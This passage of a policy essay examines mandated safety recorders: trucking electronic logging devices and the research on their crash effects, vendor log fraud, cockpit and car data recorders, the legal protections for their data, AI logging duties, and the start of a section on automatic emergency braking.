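Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a hard winter, cancels out. The researchers also split the period after the mandate into "light" enforcement, until 31 March 2018, and "strict" enforcement, from 1 April, when penalties for driving without an ELD increased. The main figures by period come from FreightWaves' *Recent study finds ELD mandate had no significant impact on crash rates*.

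| | Before the mandate | Light enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections finding an intentional hours violation, all carriers | 6% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| The same, owner-operators | 10.7% | 8% | 6% |
| The same, large carriers | 0.85% | 0.89% | 0.75% |
| Unsafe-driving violations, owner-operators | – | up 22.7% | up 35.3% |
| The same, large carriers | – | down 1.8% | up 5.5% |
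| Crashes per week, all carriers | 1,717 | 1,912 | 1,703 |

The mandate clearly improved compliance with limits on driving hours. Violations fell among owner-operators as soon as it began and fell again when penalties increased, while large carriers, which had rarely broken the limits, hardly changed. Violations then levelled off at 5 or 6 percent of owner-operators' inspections. In MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers attribute the remaining violations to inspections being so rare that some drivers still find cheating worthwhile.

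However, violations for unsafe driving rose. These include speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Owner-operators committed an average of 248 a week in the first eight months of 2017 and 356 a week in the same months of 2018, an increase of 43 percent. Violations rose 18.6 percent at carriers with two to six trucks and 6.5 percent at large carriers. The increase among owner-operators was also larger under strict enforcement than under light enforcement, as one would expect if the electronically logged time limits were causing it.

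Winter roads could explain much of the jump to 1,912 in the table's weekly crash totals, because the light-enforcement period ran from December to March. Comparing the same months of each year avoids this problem. On that basis, owner-operators had 11.6 percent more crashes in 2018, carriers with two to six trucks had a similar increase, and large carriers had a slight fall that was not statistically significant.

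This research has two versions, which news reports often confuse. The working paper, *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2019), contains the most alarming estimate, that the mandate led to between 2,290 and 3,266 more crashes a year (reported in Land Line's *A year later, a preliminary study says the ELD mandate hasn’t improved*, 2019). FMCSA had forecast 1,844 fewer.

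The peer-reviewed version, *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021), came out two years later in the *Journal of Operations Management*. It concludes that crashes at small firms "did not fall relative to large firms, and may have increased". The control group was eight large carriers that had adopted ELDs early. According to a University of Arkansas summary, the main estimates for single-truck carriers were 43 percent fewer hours violations and 26 percent more unsafe-driving violations. The published claim about crashes is much weaker than "ELDs cause 3,000 crashes a year", but it is more reliable.

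The study's main weakness is that it counts crashes rather than crashes per mile. Freight was booming in 2018, and a boom can bring in new small carriers and keep the existing ones busier. The researchers adjusted for this using an index of freight shipments and federal registrations of carriers, and the result held up. But a national index doesn't measure whether small carriers were hauling a larger share of the freight. The data also stop less than nine months after the mandate began, so drivers may have calmed down later.

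Violations are also an imperfect measure because they depend on which trucks the police watch. If officers had paid more attention to small carriers in 2018, the count would have risen even if nobody drove differently. Adjusting for the rise among large carriers reduces the raw 43 percent increase for owner-operators to about 35 percent, and the published estimate is 26 percent.

Any study would also have had difficulty detecting the benefit that FMCSA forecast. A reduction of 1,844 crashes a year is roughly 2 percent of the annual total in these data, or one week's worth. Peltzman's early study of car safety standards had the same difficulty with a small effect. Scott and colleagues have therefore not disproved a small benefit, but crashes appeared to rise among the drivers whose compliance improved most, where the benefit should have been largest.

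### Why drivers speed up

The pay system offers a simple explanation. For a driver paid by the mile:

daily income = rate per mile × average speed × hours driven

Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles by averaging 55 mph for 12 hours, but logged only 11 hours. With an electronic logging device (ELD), the driver can no longer hide the twelfth hour, and must average 60 mph to cover the same distance in 11. The ELD would record the extra hour as a violation, but it doesn't record one for the higher speed.

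Warehouse delays add to the pressure. A driver who waits five hours for a load has only nine hours left in the 14-hour window, and so cannot legally drive the full 11 hours. With a paper log, the driver could record a later start to the day. Drivers are usually not paid for this wait, and by one estimate each loses $1,300 to $1,500 a year because of it. Large carriers can avoid much of the wait by leaving an empty trailer at the customer's site and driving off with a full one. An owner-operator who cannot afford spare trailers has to wait.

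This resembles Peltzman's offsetting behaviour, in which drivers take more risks because their cars are safer, except that these drivers were making up lost time. Scott and colleagues use the criminology term "offense displacement" for switching from an offence that has become easier to catch to one that has not.

The exchange may have been bad for safety. The University of Arkansas summary describes the link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes as fairly limited, and the link with unsafe driving as much stronger. Drivers also know how tired they feel, which the clock does not measure. A trucker who crashes while over the limit faces serious legal trouble, so those who broke the rule may have driven especially carefully. If so, the ELD mostly stopped the less dangerous violations. This last argument is plausible but speculative, and truckers who dislike the rule have an obvious reason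 to favour it.

The researchers recommended more flexible hours, and FMCSA has since loosened the limits. According to Overdrive's *Study*, drivers can now pause the 14-hour clock for up to three hours a day and can spend the half-hour break on duty as long as they are not driving. Congress also repeatedly gave livestock haulers temporary waivers from the ELD mandate itself, because every extra stop on a long trip is a hazard for the animals.

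### The study that found a benefit

FMCSA had reason to expect better results. It had paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to study an earlier generation of electronic recorders. The resulting FMCSA report, *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014), used records from 11 carriers for 2008 to 2012, covering 82,943 crashes and 15.6 billion miles. It compared trucks with and without recorders, adjusting for the year, the carrier, other safety equipment and, in most models, whether the truck worked long-haul or regional routes.

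| Rate per mile | Trucks with recorders | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 12% lower | 10% to 14% lower |
| Preventable crashes | 5% lower | 2% to 8% lower |
| Federally recordable crashes | 1% lower | 8% lower to 6% higher |
| Fatigue-related crashes | 1% lower | 20% lower to 22% higher |
| Driving-related hours violations | 53% lower | 17% to 74% lower |
| Other hours violations | 49% lower | 34% to 61% lower |

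Trucks with electronic recorders had an 11.7 percent lower crash rate and about half the hours-of-service violations of trucks without them. This study's great advantage over the later one is its data on how far each truck drove and whether it had a recorder.

If recorders work by reducing fatigue, fatigue-related crashes should fall the most, but in the Virginia Tech study they fell by only 1 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The team attributed the lack of a significant reduction to small numbers, which is a fair explanation for the 987 fatigue-related crashes but a less convincing one for the nearly 9,000 federally recordable crashes. The confidence interval for recordable crashes rules out a reduction of more than 8 percent, but not the reduction of about 2 percent that FMCSA later forecast. Scott and colleagues also counted federally recordable crashes, and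 neither study found that electronic logs reduced these serious crashes, so the two studies' findings are closer than their headline results.

Preventable crashes, meaning those a driver could have avoided, fell by less than crashes overall, which is odd for a device meant to work by improving driving. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the preventable-crash model left out the type of route, but the pattern suggests that the trucks with recorders differed from the others in some way the adjustments missed.

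The underlying problem is selection, because nobody assigned the recorders at random. The researchers dropped a twelfth carrier from the analysis because it had given recorders mainly to new drivers, and the remaining 11 may have favored certain drivers in less obvious ways. Only six of the 11 used recorders for drivers' logs, and at three of those six, trucks with recorders had more crashes per mile than trucks without. A single carrier accounted for 58 percent of the crashes among equipped trucks, so the overall result depends heavily on what else was happening at that company.

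One carrier provided a before-and-after comparison, which showed that its crash rate fell by 45 percent after it adopted electronic recorders. The carrier had also begun to put more effort into predictive analytics at about the same time, and the researchers declined to attribute the drop to the recorders.

Nearly all of these carriers were large, and those with recorders had chosen to buy them. A firm that makes that choice probably wants its drivers to stay within their legal hours, and may plan their routes so that they can. A mandate also covers firms that did not want recorders, so the findings may not apply to them. Early studies of seatbelts had the same problem.

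The trucking industry also disputed the claim that drivers sped up. Steve Bryan, the chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, told the trade magazine CCJ that the industry had seen a "dramatic" drop in speeding violations between the eight months before 1 April 2018 and the eight months after. The proposed reason was that many carriers buy ELDs as part of a larger tracking system that also reports speed to the office, and drivers slow down when the office can see their speed.

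Both findings could be true, since large fleets account for much of the industry's driving and an owner-operator has no office to report to. Bryan's "before" period also includes more than three months when the mandate was already in force, and covers different seasons from the "after" period. An industry-wide total can't disprove a finding about small carriers, but it is a good reason not to say that truckers in general drove faster.

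FMCSA has not determined whether the mandate has improved safety, and FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the government cannot confirm it either way.

### Devices that helped drivers cheat

These measures of compliance all come from inspections, and inspectors rely mainly on the logs, so they count a well-falsified log as a legal day. The 43 percent fall in hours violations is therefore a fall in detected violations, and the true fall may be smaller. It is almost certainly not zero, because drivers who could still work as long as they liked would have had no new reason to hurry.

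Self-certification created the opportunity for fraud by letting vendors put their own devices on FMCSA's register. The mandate quickly created a large captive market, and many new suppliers entered it. Their customers are carriers, some of which prefer logs they can alter to accurate ones, so a vendor that offers only accurate logs will lose those sales. Carmakers also certify their own products, but their customers rarely want weaker safety equipment.

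*133 ELDs Revoked as ATA Pushes Certification Reform* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that FMCSA alleges some vendors erased driving time and created false rest periods at a carrier's request, and that some supplied false logs during inspections. Other logs implied that trucks had travelled at up to 130 mph, because someone had shortened the driving time without shortening the trip. Investigators have also found logs with an invented second driver. Truckers had to falsify paper logs themselves, but a dishonest ELD vendor could do it for them and produce a record that looked more trustworthy.

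In late 2025, after complaints about faked logs had increased, FMCSA tightened its vetting of new devices but kept self-certification. It was also taking devices off the register. Wilkens (2026), in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*, counts at least 79 revocations between January 2025 and June 2026.

The largest removal came on 12 November 2026, when FMCSA revoked 121 devices and vendors withdrew another 12 themselves. *Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) therefore gives the total as 133, while *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (FleetOwner, 2026) counts only the revocations. With the earlier 79, FMCSA made at least 200 revocations in less than two years. These were not necessarily all for fraud, since a device can also be revoked for failing to meet the technical standard or other registration requirements.

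Carriers have 60 days to replace a revoked device, and after that, inspectors can order trucks still using it off the road. Even so, the American Trucking Associations (ATA) and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) both backed the November removals, according to *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals* (Guthrie, 2026). ATA's large members had supported the mandate, while OOIDA had fought it. Honest carriers have a reason to support the removals, because they compete for loads with carriers whose drivers can work 16 hours a day.

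Revoking an ELD may leave its software in use in other devices. Wilkens, who directs cybersecurity at the National Motor Freight Traffic Association, warns that many ELDs with different brand names run on the same underlying platform. FMCSA can revoke one brand while dozens of related products stay on the register, even if the fault is in code they share, and a carrier that liked the old device can buy one of those instead. Takata's defective inflators were also installed in many brands of car, but the carmakers had no wish to keep them.

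### Would independent certification fix it?

Four days after the November removals, the ATA published a plan with six recommendations. The most important is to adopt third-party certification, as in Canada. Lockridge (2026), in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*, notes that FMCSA could carry out three of the six fairly quickly without new regulations.

Independent testing would probably keep out devices that never met the standard, including those from vendors who registered without understanding it. It would do less to prevent fraud, because the device a vendor sends to the laboratory may work perfectly. Much of the alleged cheating happened later, when someone altered the records of a truck already on the road. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly passed their approval tests but exceeded emissions limits in normal driving.

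The ATA seems to be aware of this. Its plan also calls for better fraud detection and for certification reviews that continue after a device is listed, according to FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026). Checks on live data look more promising than a single laboratory test. A simple automatic check could flag impossible entries, such as a loaded truck averaging 130 mph. Comparing logs with fuel receipts or toll records would catch subtler edits, but it would also mean more work for inspectors and more surveillance of drivers.

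In its case for urgency, the ATA cites an analysis by the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of enforcement officials and industry. The analysis found that fleets with violations for ELD tampering had a 56 percent higher rate of reportable crashes, though the full report has not yet been released. If tampering caused that difference, it would be strong evidence that hours limits save lives and that fraud has been hiding the mandate's benefit.

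This is only a correlation, though, and it could have several other explanations. A firm that falsifies its logs may also neglect its brakes and hire drivers whom other firms have rejected. Investigators examine logs after crashes, so a fleet that crashes often is more likely to be caught tampering. And if the crash rate is per truck rather than per mile, fleets that cheat to drive further will have more crashes simply because they cover more miles.

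The November removals offer a way to test whether hours fraud causes crashes. When the 60 days run out in January 2027, carriers that relied on the revoked devices will have to switch, whether or not they change anything else about their operations. If fraud does cause crashes, those carriers' crash rates should fall relative to those of similar carriers whose devices recorded hours accurately all along. The test would work only if the replacement devices also record hours accurately.

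## Who uses the data that mandated recorders collect?

Inspectors read truckers' electronic logs to check their hours, but many trucking companies also use the data to manage their drivers. Other safety recorders have a similar problem. Governments require or regulate them for a narrow purpose, such as investigating crashes, and then other people find uses for the data.

American law restricts the use of aircraft cockpit recordings more strictly than the use of data from cars or trucks. A car's crash data belongs to the car's owner, but courts can give others access to it. The law does little to limit what trucking companies do with logs. AI logs have few of the protections that cockpit recordings have.

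### In the cockpit

Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores sound, including the pilots' conversations, radio traffic, alarms and engine noise. It runs whenever the aircraft has power and continually overwrites its oldest audio.

The first cockpit voice recorders, in 1966, kept 30 minutes of audio, and the American minimum later rose to two hours. The Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raised it to 25 hours for new aircraft, at an extra cost of no more than about $5,200 per recorder.

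Crews often fly on after a near miss, and the recorder can then overwrite the audio of the event. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet landing at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline learned how serious this was, the recorder had overwritten the audio. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, listed 14 cases of lost recordings between 2003 and 2018, and by January 2024 the same problem had affected at least 14 more investigations.

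A cockpit voice recorder that keeps 25 hours of everything pilots say at work is intrusive, but several legal limits make it less so. Federal law prohibits the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio to the public, and the agency publishes only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident.

The U.S. Code also limits lawyers' access to the recording. A party to a lawsuit can obtain it only if a judge has reviewed it in private and decided that the party cannot get a fair trial with the transcript alone. The judge must then restrict its use to that case and its disclosure to people who need it, and must seal it if it becomes evidence. Nobody may use the NTSB's accident report in a suit for damages.

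The FAA may not use a cockpit recording to fine pilots or act against their licences. The international rules have the same aim. Under Annex 13 of the civil aviation convention, as quoted in training slides from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the "sole objective" of an investigation is prevention, not assigning blame or liability.

These limits have a large gap because they don't cover airlines. After an investigation, the recorder goes back to its owner, and the FAA told worried pilots that it has no jurisdiction over what owners do with the data. The largest American pilots' union raised this as an objection. One Mile at a Time's *FAA Extends Cockpit Voice Recorder Rule To 25 Hours, Despite Pilot Pushback* quotes it as arguing that the law binds the NTSB but "does not prevent airlines or others from disclosing that information".

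Of the 114 comments on the FAA's proposal, 37 raised privacy concerns. Some commenters feared discipline over earlier, unrelated flights whose recordings a two-hour recorder would have erased. A longer recording is more useful to investigators, but most of the extra hours will have nothing to do with any accident.

Protection also varies between countries. IFALPA's *Protection of All Cockpit Recordings* (2023), a position paper from the international pilots' federation, criticizes Annex 13 for not defining "cockpit recording", which leaves each state to decide which devices are protected. American pilots told the FAA that some countries use recordings in criminal cases.

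The usual argument for confidentiality is that pilots will talk less freely if they expect an employer or prosecutor to listen, and that this is dangerous. This is plausible but hard to prove. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that a Canadian judge found no evidence that disclosing recordings inhibited what pilots said. Privacy is a simpler justification and doesn't depend on any effect on safety. ICAO acknowledged in older guidance that pilots may see compulsory recording as an invasion of privacy that other professions don't have to accept.

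In 2026, people used AI tools to get around the ban on releasing audio. The NTSB had long published images of the sound spectrum from cockpit recordings, which show the strength of each frequency over time. According to NTSB's *Docket Status*, people reconstructed approximate audio from these images for several investigations, including that of UPS flight 2976, which crashed in Louisville in 2025.

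People turned material that the NTSB had published into cockpit audio recordings. One of them told NPR that it took about ten minutes (*The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*, 2026). He kept his recording to himself, but others posted theirs. The NTSB had followed the law as it understood it, and the material was harmless when it was published. In response, the agency temporarily took its public files on every investigation offline.

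### The recorder in the car

A car's event data recorder (EDR) stores much less than a cockpit recorder and does not record conversation. It continually overwrites a few seconds of data in temporary memory and saves the data permanently only after a crash or similar event, such as an airbag firing.

The United States has never required event data recorders, but since September 2012 an "if equipped" rule has set the format for any recorder that a manufacturer chooses to install in a light vehicle. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) describes 15 data elements that every such recorder must store, including speed, accelerator position, whether the brake was on, and how much the car's speed changed in the impact. The manufacturer must also make a tool for downloading the data commercially available.

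NHTSA proposed requiring recorders in 2012 and withdrew the proposal in 2019 because nearly every new car already had one. It estimated that 99.5 percent of model year 2021 light vehicles had a recorder that met its standard. The standard was unusually successful for a rule that didn't require installation, because manufacturers had their own reasons to want the data and NHTSA only had to make it uniform.

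The recorded period turned out to be too short. The original rule required five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings a second. Researchers at Virginia Tech found that this missed the start of the driver's steering in 80 percent of rear-end crashes, 64 percent of intersection crashes and 88 percent of crashes in which the car left the road. They calculated that 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions in 90 percent of cases. NHTSA therefore raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second:

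before: 5 seconds × 2 readings per second = 10 readings

after: 20 seconds × 10 readings per second = 200 readings

With ten readings a second, an investigator can tell whether a driver pressed the wrong pedal, or whether the anti-lock brakes came on in the half second between two of the old readings.

In May 2026, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed carmakers' September 2027 compliance deadline. A quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, half from September 2029, three-quarters from September 2030, and all from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until September 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until September 2033.

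The upgrade costs only $0.87 to $2.20 per car, but manufacturers objected to redesigning models in the middle of their production cycle. They warned that they might switch some recorders off until the new design was ready, and NHTSA cited this threat as a reason for the delay. Manufacturers could make the threat only because the rule is an "if equipped" rule, which sets standards for recorders but doesn't require cars to have them. Such a rule works well while the industry wants the device, but it gives the regulator little leverage in a dispute.

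NHTSA could not estimate how many lives the longer recordings would save. A recorder's benefit depends on somebody using the data to improve a car, a road or a regulation, because the recorder does not protect anyone in the crash it records. In 2010, for example, NHTSA collected data from Toyota's recorders to investigate complaints that cars had accelerated by themselves, and the resulting study helped find the cause of each crash.

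The European Union does require EDRs. Its General Safety Regulation of 2019 has applied to new types of cars and vans since July 2022 and to all new ones since July 2024. Drivers cannot switch the recorder off. The regulation limits the data more tightly than American law does. The recorder may not store the last four characters of the vehicle's serial number or anything else that would identify the car or its owner. National authorities may obtain the data only for accident research and analysis, including the approval of vehicle systems.

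The European recorder is designed mainly for studying large numbers of crashes. Lawyers value the American one because its data can also help establish who was at fault in a particular crash.

### Lawsuits, warrants and insurance

Congress settled who owns the American data in the Driver Privacy Act of 2015. The data belong to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015), its report on the bill, lists five situations in which someone else may retrieve them:

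- a court or administrative authority authorises it;
- the owner or lessee consents, or has agreed to a subscription that describes how the data will be used;
- NHTSA needs the data for an investigation or inspection;
- emergency responders need the data to help someone;
- researchers use the data to study traffic safety without identifying the owner or the car.

The exception for courts is broad. Unlike the law on cockpit recordings, the Act doesn't require a judge to review the data in private first, or to find that a fair trial depends on them. According to Mondaq's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015 Addresses Privacy Concerns*, EDR data can be "extremely valuable" in deciding fault and liability. Utah law expressly allows the data to be released when they are subject to discovery (the exchange of evidence before a trial) in a criminal prosecution or a civil claim over a crash.

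That outcome isn't necessarily bad, because drivers' accounts of crashes are often wrong or self-serving, and recorder data can clear an innocent driver as easily as it can help convict a guilty one. But nearly every new American car carries a recorder whose data could be used against its owner, which Congress never explicitly decided to require.

Whether police need a warrant to download a recorder's data has depended partly on the state. In *Mobley v. State* (2019), Georgia's Supreme Court ruled that officers had conducted an unlawful search when they downloaded data from a car without a warrant at the scene of a fatal crash. The data indicated that the car had been traveling at nearly 100 mph, and the court ruled that the trial court should have excluded this evidence.

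A California appeals court had taken the opposite view in *People v. Diaz* (2013), reasoning that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy in speed and braking on a public road. A New Jersey statute, *Chapter 60* (2015), allows access to the data with a search warrant or court order, or with a grand jury subpoena if the data do not show the vehicle's location.

The law firm Hirst Applegate points out that the Act's consent exception requires permission from "an owner", who need not be the person who owned the car when it crashed. An insurer that pays out on a wrecked car commonly takes ownership of it, and on that reading could then consent to its own download of the data.

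Legal ownership also doesn't physically secure the data. Someone with the commercial tool and access to the car's diagnostic port may be able to copy them. A working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers asked NHTSA to require an encrypted lock with a key for the owner. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond the rule it had proposed, and said the Driver Privacy Act dealt with privacy concerns.

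The Act covers only the event data recorder. Its largest omission is the data that modern cars send to their manufacturers over mobile networks. Those data can describe every trip.

General Motors (GM) collected such data through Smart Driver, a feature of its OnStar service. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, alleged that GM used a misleading process to sign customers up, collected precise location and driving behaviour data from millions of vehicles, and sold it without customers' consent. Engadget's *FTC finalizes GM punishment over driver data sharing scandal* reports that data brokers passed the data to insurers, which raised some drivers' premiums.

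The FTC made its settlement with GM final on 14 January 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026). For five years, GM may not give driving or location data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, it must, with some exceptions, get customers' express consent before collecting or sharing data from connected vehicles, and it must let customers obtain their data and ask GM to delete it.

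The Smart Driver data did not come from the EDR, though people sometimes cite the case as an example of what happens to data from mandated black boxes. Smart Driver was a commercial product that no safety rule required, and it reported on ordinary driving rather than the seconds around a crash. The case is better evidence that a narrow privacy law can miss the main risk. Congress protected 20 seconds of data in the one device that regulators had standardised, but the law did not cover the car's other systems, which could report on the owner all day.

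### How the truck's log became a management tool

Trucking is the clearest case of a government-mandated device helping employers watch their workers. Karen Levy, a sociologist and legal scholar at Cornell University, describes it in *Data Driven* (2022). Levy began fieldwork in 2011, talking to truckers at truck stops and trade shows, visiting trucking firms, observing inspections, and interviewing managers, officials and technology vendors. The book also draws on legal documents and the trade press.

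Once a firm has paid for an electronic log and its mobile connection, adding other functions costs little. Levy found that vendors sold hours-tracking as part of fleet management systems that also reported location, speed, fuel use and hard braking. Some firms scored drivers, ranked them and tied bonuses to the scores. Later products added cameras that monitored the driver's face for signs of tiredness.

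The data weakened drivers' position in arguments with dispatchers. A driver used to know far more than the office about the weather, the traffic and their own fatigue, and could use that knowledge to refuse an unreasonable request. With a live log, a dispatcher can see, for example, that the truck has stopped and that the driver can legally drive for three more hours. The log doesn't show why the driver stopped, and a driver who says "I'm tired" has to justify stopping with legal hours left.

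A device meant to prevent tired driving can help an employer pressure a tired driver to get back on the road. A court threw out the first version of the mandate in 2011 because of this danger.

Congress and FMCSA responded with limits, but most of them don't restrict how carriers use the data to manage drivers. The 2012 law lets the government use log data only to enforce truck safety rules. FMCSA's 2015 rule prohibits carriers from using the device to harass drivers, but it defines harassment as pressing a driver to break the hours limits or to drive while ill or too tired to be safe. Carriers can usually use the data to rank drivers, cut bonuses or question every stop without breaking the rule.

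Levy's interviews and observation show how this monitoring works but not how common it is. Much of the fieldwork took place before the mandate began in 2017, at firms that had bought the systems voluntarily. Large fleets had tracked trucks by satellite since the late 1980s, so the mandate did not create employer surveillance, but it probably spread the equipment to smaller firms that would not otherwise have bought it.

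Monitoring may also have improved safety. If the data firm Vigillo was right that drivers slow down when the office watches them, this secondary use of the data did more for safety than the hours log itself. But legislators debated a rule about hours, and there was no comparable public decision about whether employers should score drivers' braking.

### Logs for AI systems

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, track the system's performance after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. The developer and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise, and authorities can demand access.

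The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

For most systems, Article 12 states the purpose of the log but leaves its contents to the developer and to technical standards. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. The rest of the article is much vaguer than the American list of 15 elements for cars, so two firms could both comply and still produce logs that an investigator cannot compare.

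Researchers had already proposed something closer to a flight recorder. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot should continuously record its sensor readings and relevant parts of its internal state, so that if it hurt someone, investigators could work out why. Gregory Falco and colleagues proposed in *Governing AI safety through independent audits* (2021) that highly automated systems keep audit trails for independent auditors to examine.

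In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues extended the idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They considered activity logs, agent identifiers and real-time monitoring, and warned that these measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever holds the data.

That warning matters more for a chatbot than for a robot arm, because a robot's log is mostly about the robot. To find out why a chatbot gave a dangerous answer, an investigator needs the conversation, which may include the user's medical history, legal troubles or marriage. A chat log is therefore more like a cockpit voice recording than flight data, but it records a customer, often at home, rather than a professional at work.

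A lawsuit has already shown that such logs can be put to new uses. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered it to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The order covered consumer accounts and many business customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose agreements required OpenAI to keep none of their data.

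OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. Its general duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October, but the logs it had already saved stayed available for the case. The court then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

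The court gave users some protection. The sample was a tiny fraction of the total, OpenAI had to remove identifying information, and a protective order restricted who could see it. But the court used the ordinary rules of evidence, which weigh relevance against burden. Millions of people who had nothing to do with the dispute had their deleted chats kept for months because of a copyright claim. Removing names also may not be enough, since people describe themselves in what they write. In a recent example, later tools could reverse the NTSB's spectrum images, which were supposed to be a safe version of private data.

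### Who made this picture?

Provenance records raise a related problem because they could reveal who made an image as well as how it was made. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in generated media and offer a free tool to read them, and it directly addresses the risk of identifying the creator.

The Act distinguishes personal provenance data from system provenance data. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), personal provenance data contain personal information, or details of a device, system or service that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. System provenance data describe the type of device or service that made the content, or the content's authenticity, and cannot reasonably be traced to a user.

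According to TechInformed, the detection tool may show system data but must withhold personal data. The provider generally may not collect personal information from people who use the tool, keep their files longer than necessary, or retain any personal provenance data it finds in them. So a woman who uploads a suspicious picture of herself should not have to worry that the company will add it to a database.

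This is better than the protection for most recorders, but it mainly covers reading the mark. The hidden disclosure must include the time of creation and a unique identifier. Neither names anybody, but a provider that records which account generated which file could match the identifier to a customer, and a court could order it to do so. People might welcome this when the file is a fake nude of a schoolgirl but find it alarming when the file is a cartoon of a politician. The Act's definition depends on whether data are "reasonably capable" of being linked to a user, which may be true for the provider but not for a stranger.

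A bill to revise the Act, SB 1000, was still before the Assembly in August 2026. It would let the tool display a creator's personal information if the creator expressly agreed, which would help artists who want credit. Providers would first have to warn that nobody can retract the information from copies already in circulation, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The bill would also bar providers from selling or sharing personal information they get through the tool, except as the law requires.

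### Do AI logs have the cockpit's protections?

Mostly they don't. The table compares cockpit recordings with chatbot conversations in the United States and with the logs the EU will require for high-risk systems.

| | Cockpit audio, US | Chatbot conversations, US | High-risk AI logs, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the data last | 25 hours in new aircraft, then overwritten | Set by the company, unless a court intervenes | At least six months |
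| Who investigates accidents | NTSB, which cannot punish anyone | No equivalent body | Authorities that can also impose fines |
| Use by the regulator to punish | Barred for the FAA | No general bar | Allowed |
| Use in lawsuits | After a judge's private review, under seal | Ordinary rules of evidence | Ordinary national rules |
| Use by the firm holding the data | Outside the FAA's control | Company policy and general privacy law | General data protection law |

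Pilots' objections suggest which limits matter most. They accepted cockpit microphones for decades, and when the FAA proposed a longer recording, much of their concern was about airlines, prosecutors and foreign governments, which the American limits don't cover. Separating the body that investigates from those that punish seems especially valuable, because the NTSB can then ask what went wrong without also deciding whose licence to take.

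Short storage may be just as important, and it is the easiest protection to copy. A cockpit recorder or an EDR overwrites nearly everything it captures, and the EDR saves data only when something has gone wrong. An AI developer could do much the same by deleting ordinary conversations quickly and keeping those connected to a serious incident, but recognising the incident is difficult. A crash is obvious within seconds, whereas someone may discover only months later that an AI system rejected job applicants unfairly or helped plan a fraud. The EU's six-month minimum makes sense for such harms, even though it leaves much more data that others may want.

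Copying the cockpit rules in full could also mainly protect the company whose AI product did the harm. The limits on cockpit audio exist largely to protect the crew, who are individuals with careers to lose. If legislators gave AI logs the same protection from use in lawsuits, an injured person might never see the evidence. It would be better to protect users from having their conversations published, sold or searched for unrelated purposes, and to let people harmed by an AI system obtain the relevant logs from its developer under seal.

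## What does automatic emergency braking show about safeguards that can misfire?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has roughly halved front-to-rear crashes among cars that have it, and most new American cars had it before any federal standard required it. NHTSA has since written a much stricter standard, which requires AEB to work at higher speeds and in the dark, but now wants to delay it because cars can't reliably pass.

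Automatic emergency braking is more like an AI safeguard than a seatbelt is, because its software has to detect danger from uncertain evidence. It can fail to brake for a stopped truck, or it can brake hard when there is no danger. A filter that screens requests to a chatbot can make the same two kinds of mistake.

### How the car decides to brake

AEB begins with a camera, a radar or both, which detect vehicles and often people ahead. Software estimates how far away each one is and how fast the gap is closing, which gives the time left before a crash:

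time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

When that time gets too short, the car warns the driver. If the driver does nothing, the car brakes by itself, and if the driver brakes too gently, the car adds braking force.

The hard part is deciding when to brake. Suppose a car heading for a stationary obstacle can lose 8 metres per second of speed every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. The last moment at which it can brake and still stop in time is:

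latest time to collision = speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

at 25 mph: 11.2 / 16 ≈ 0.7 seconds, or 8 metres away

at 62 mph: 27.7 / 16 ≈ 1.7 seconds, or 48 metres away

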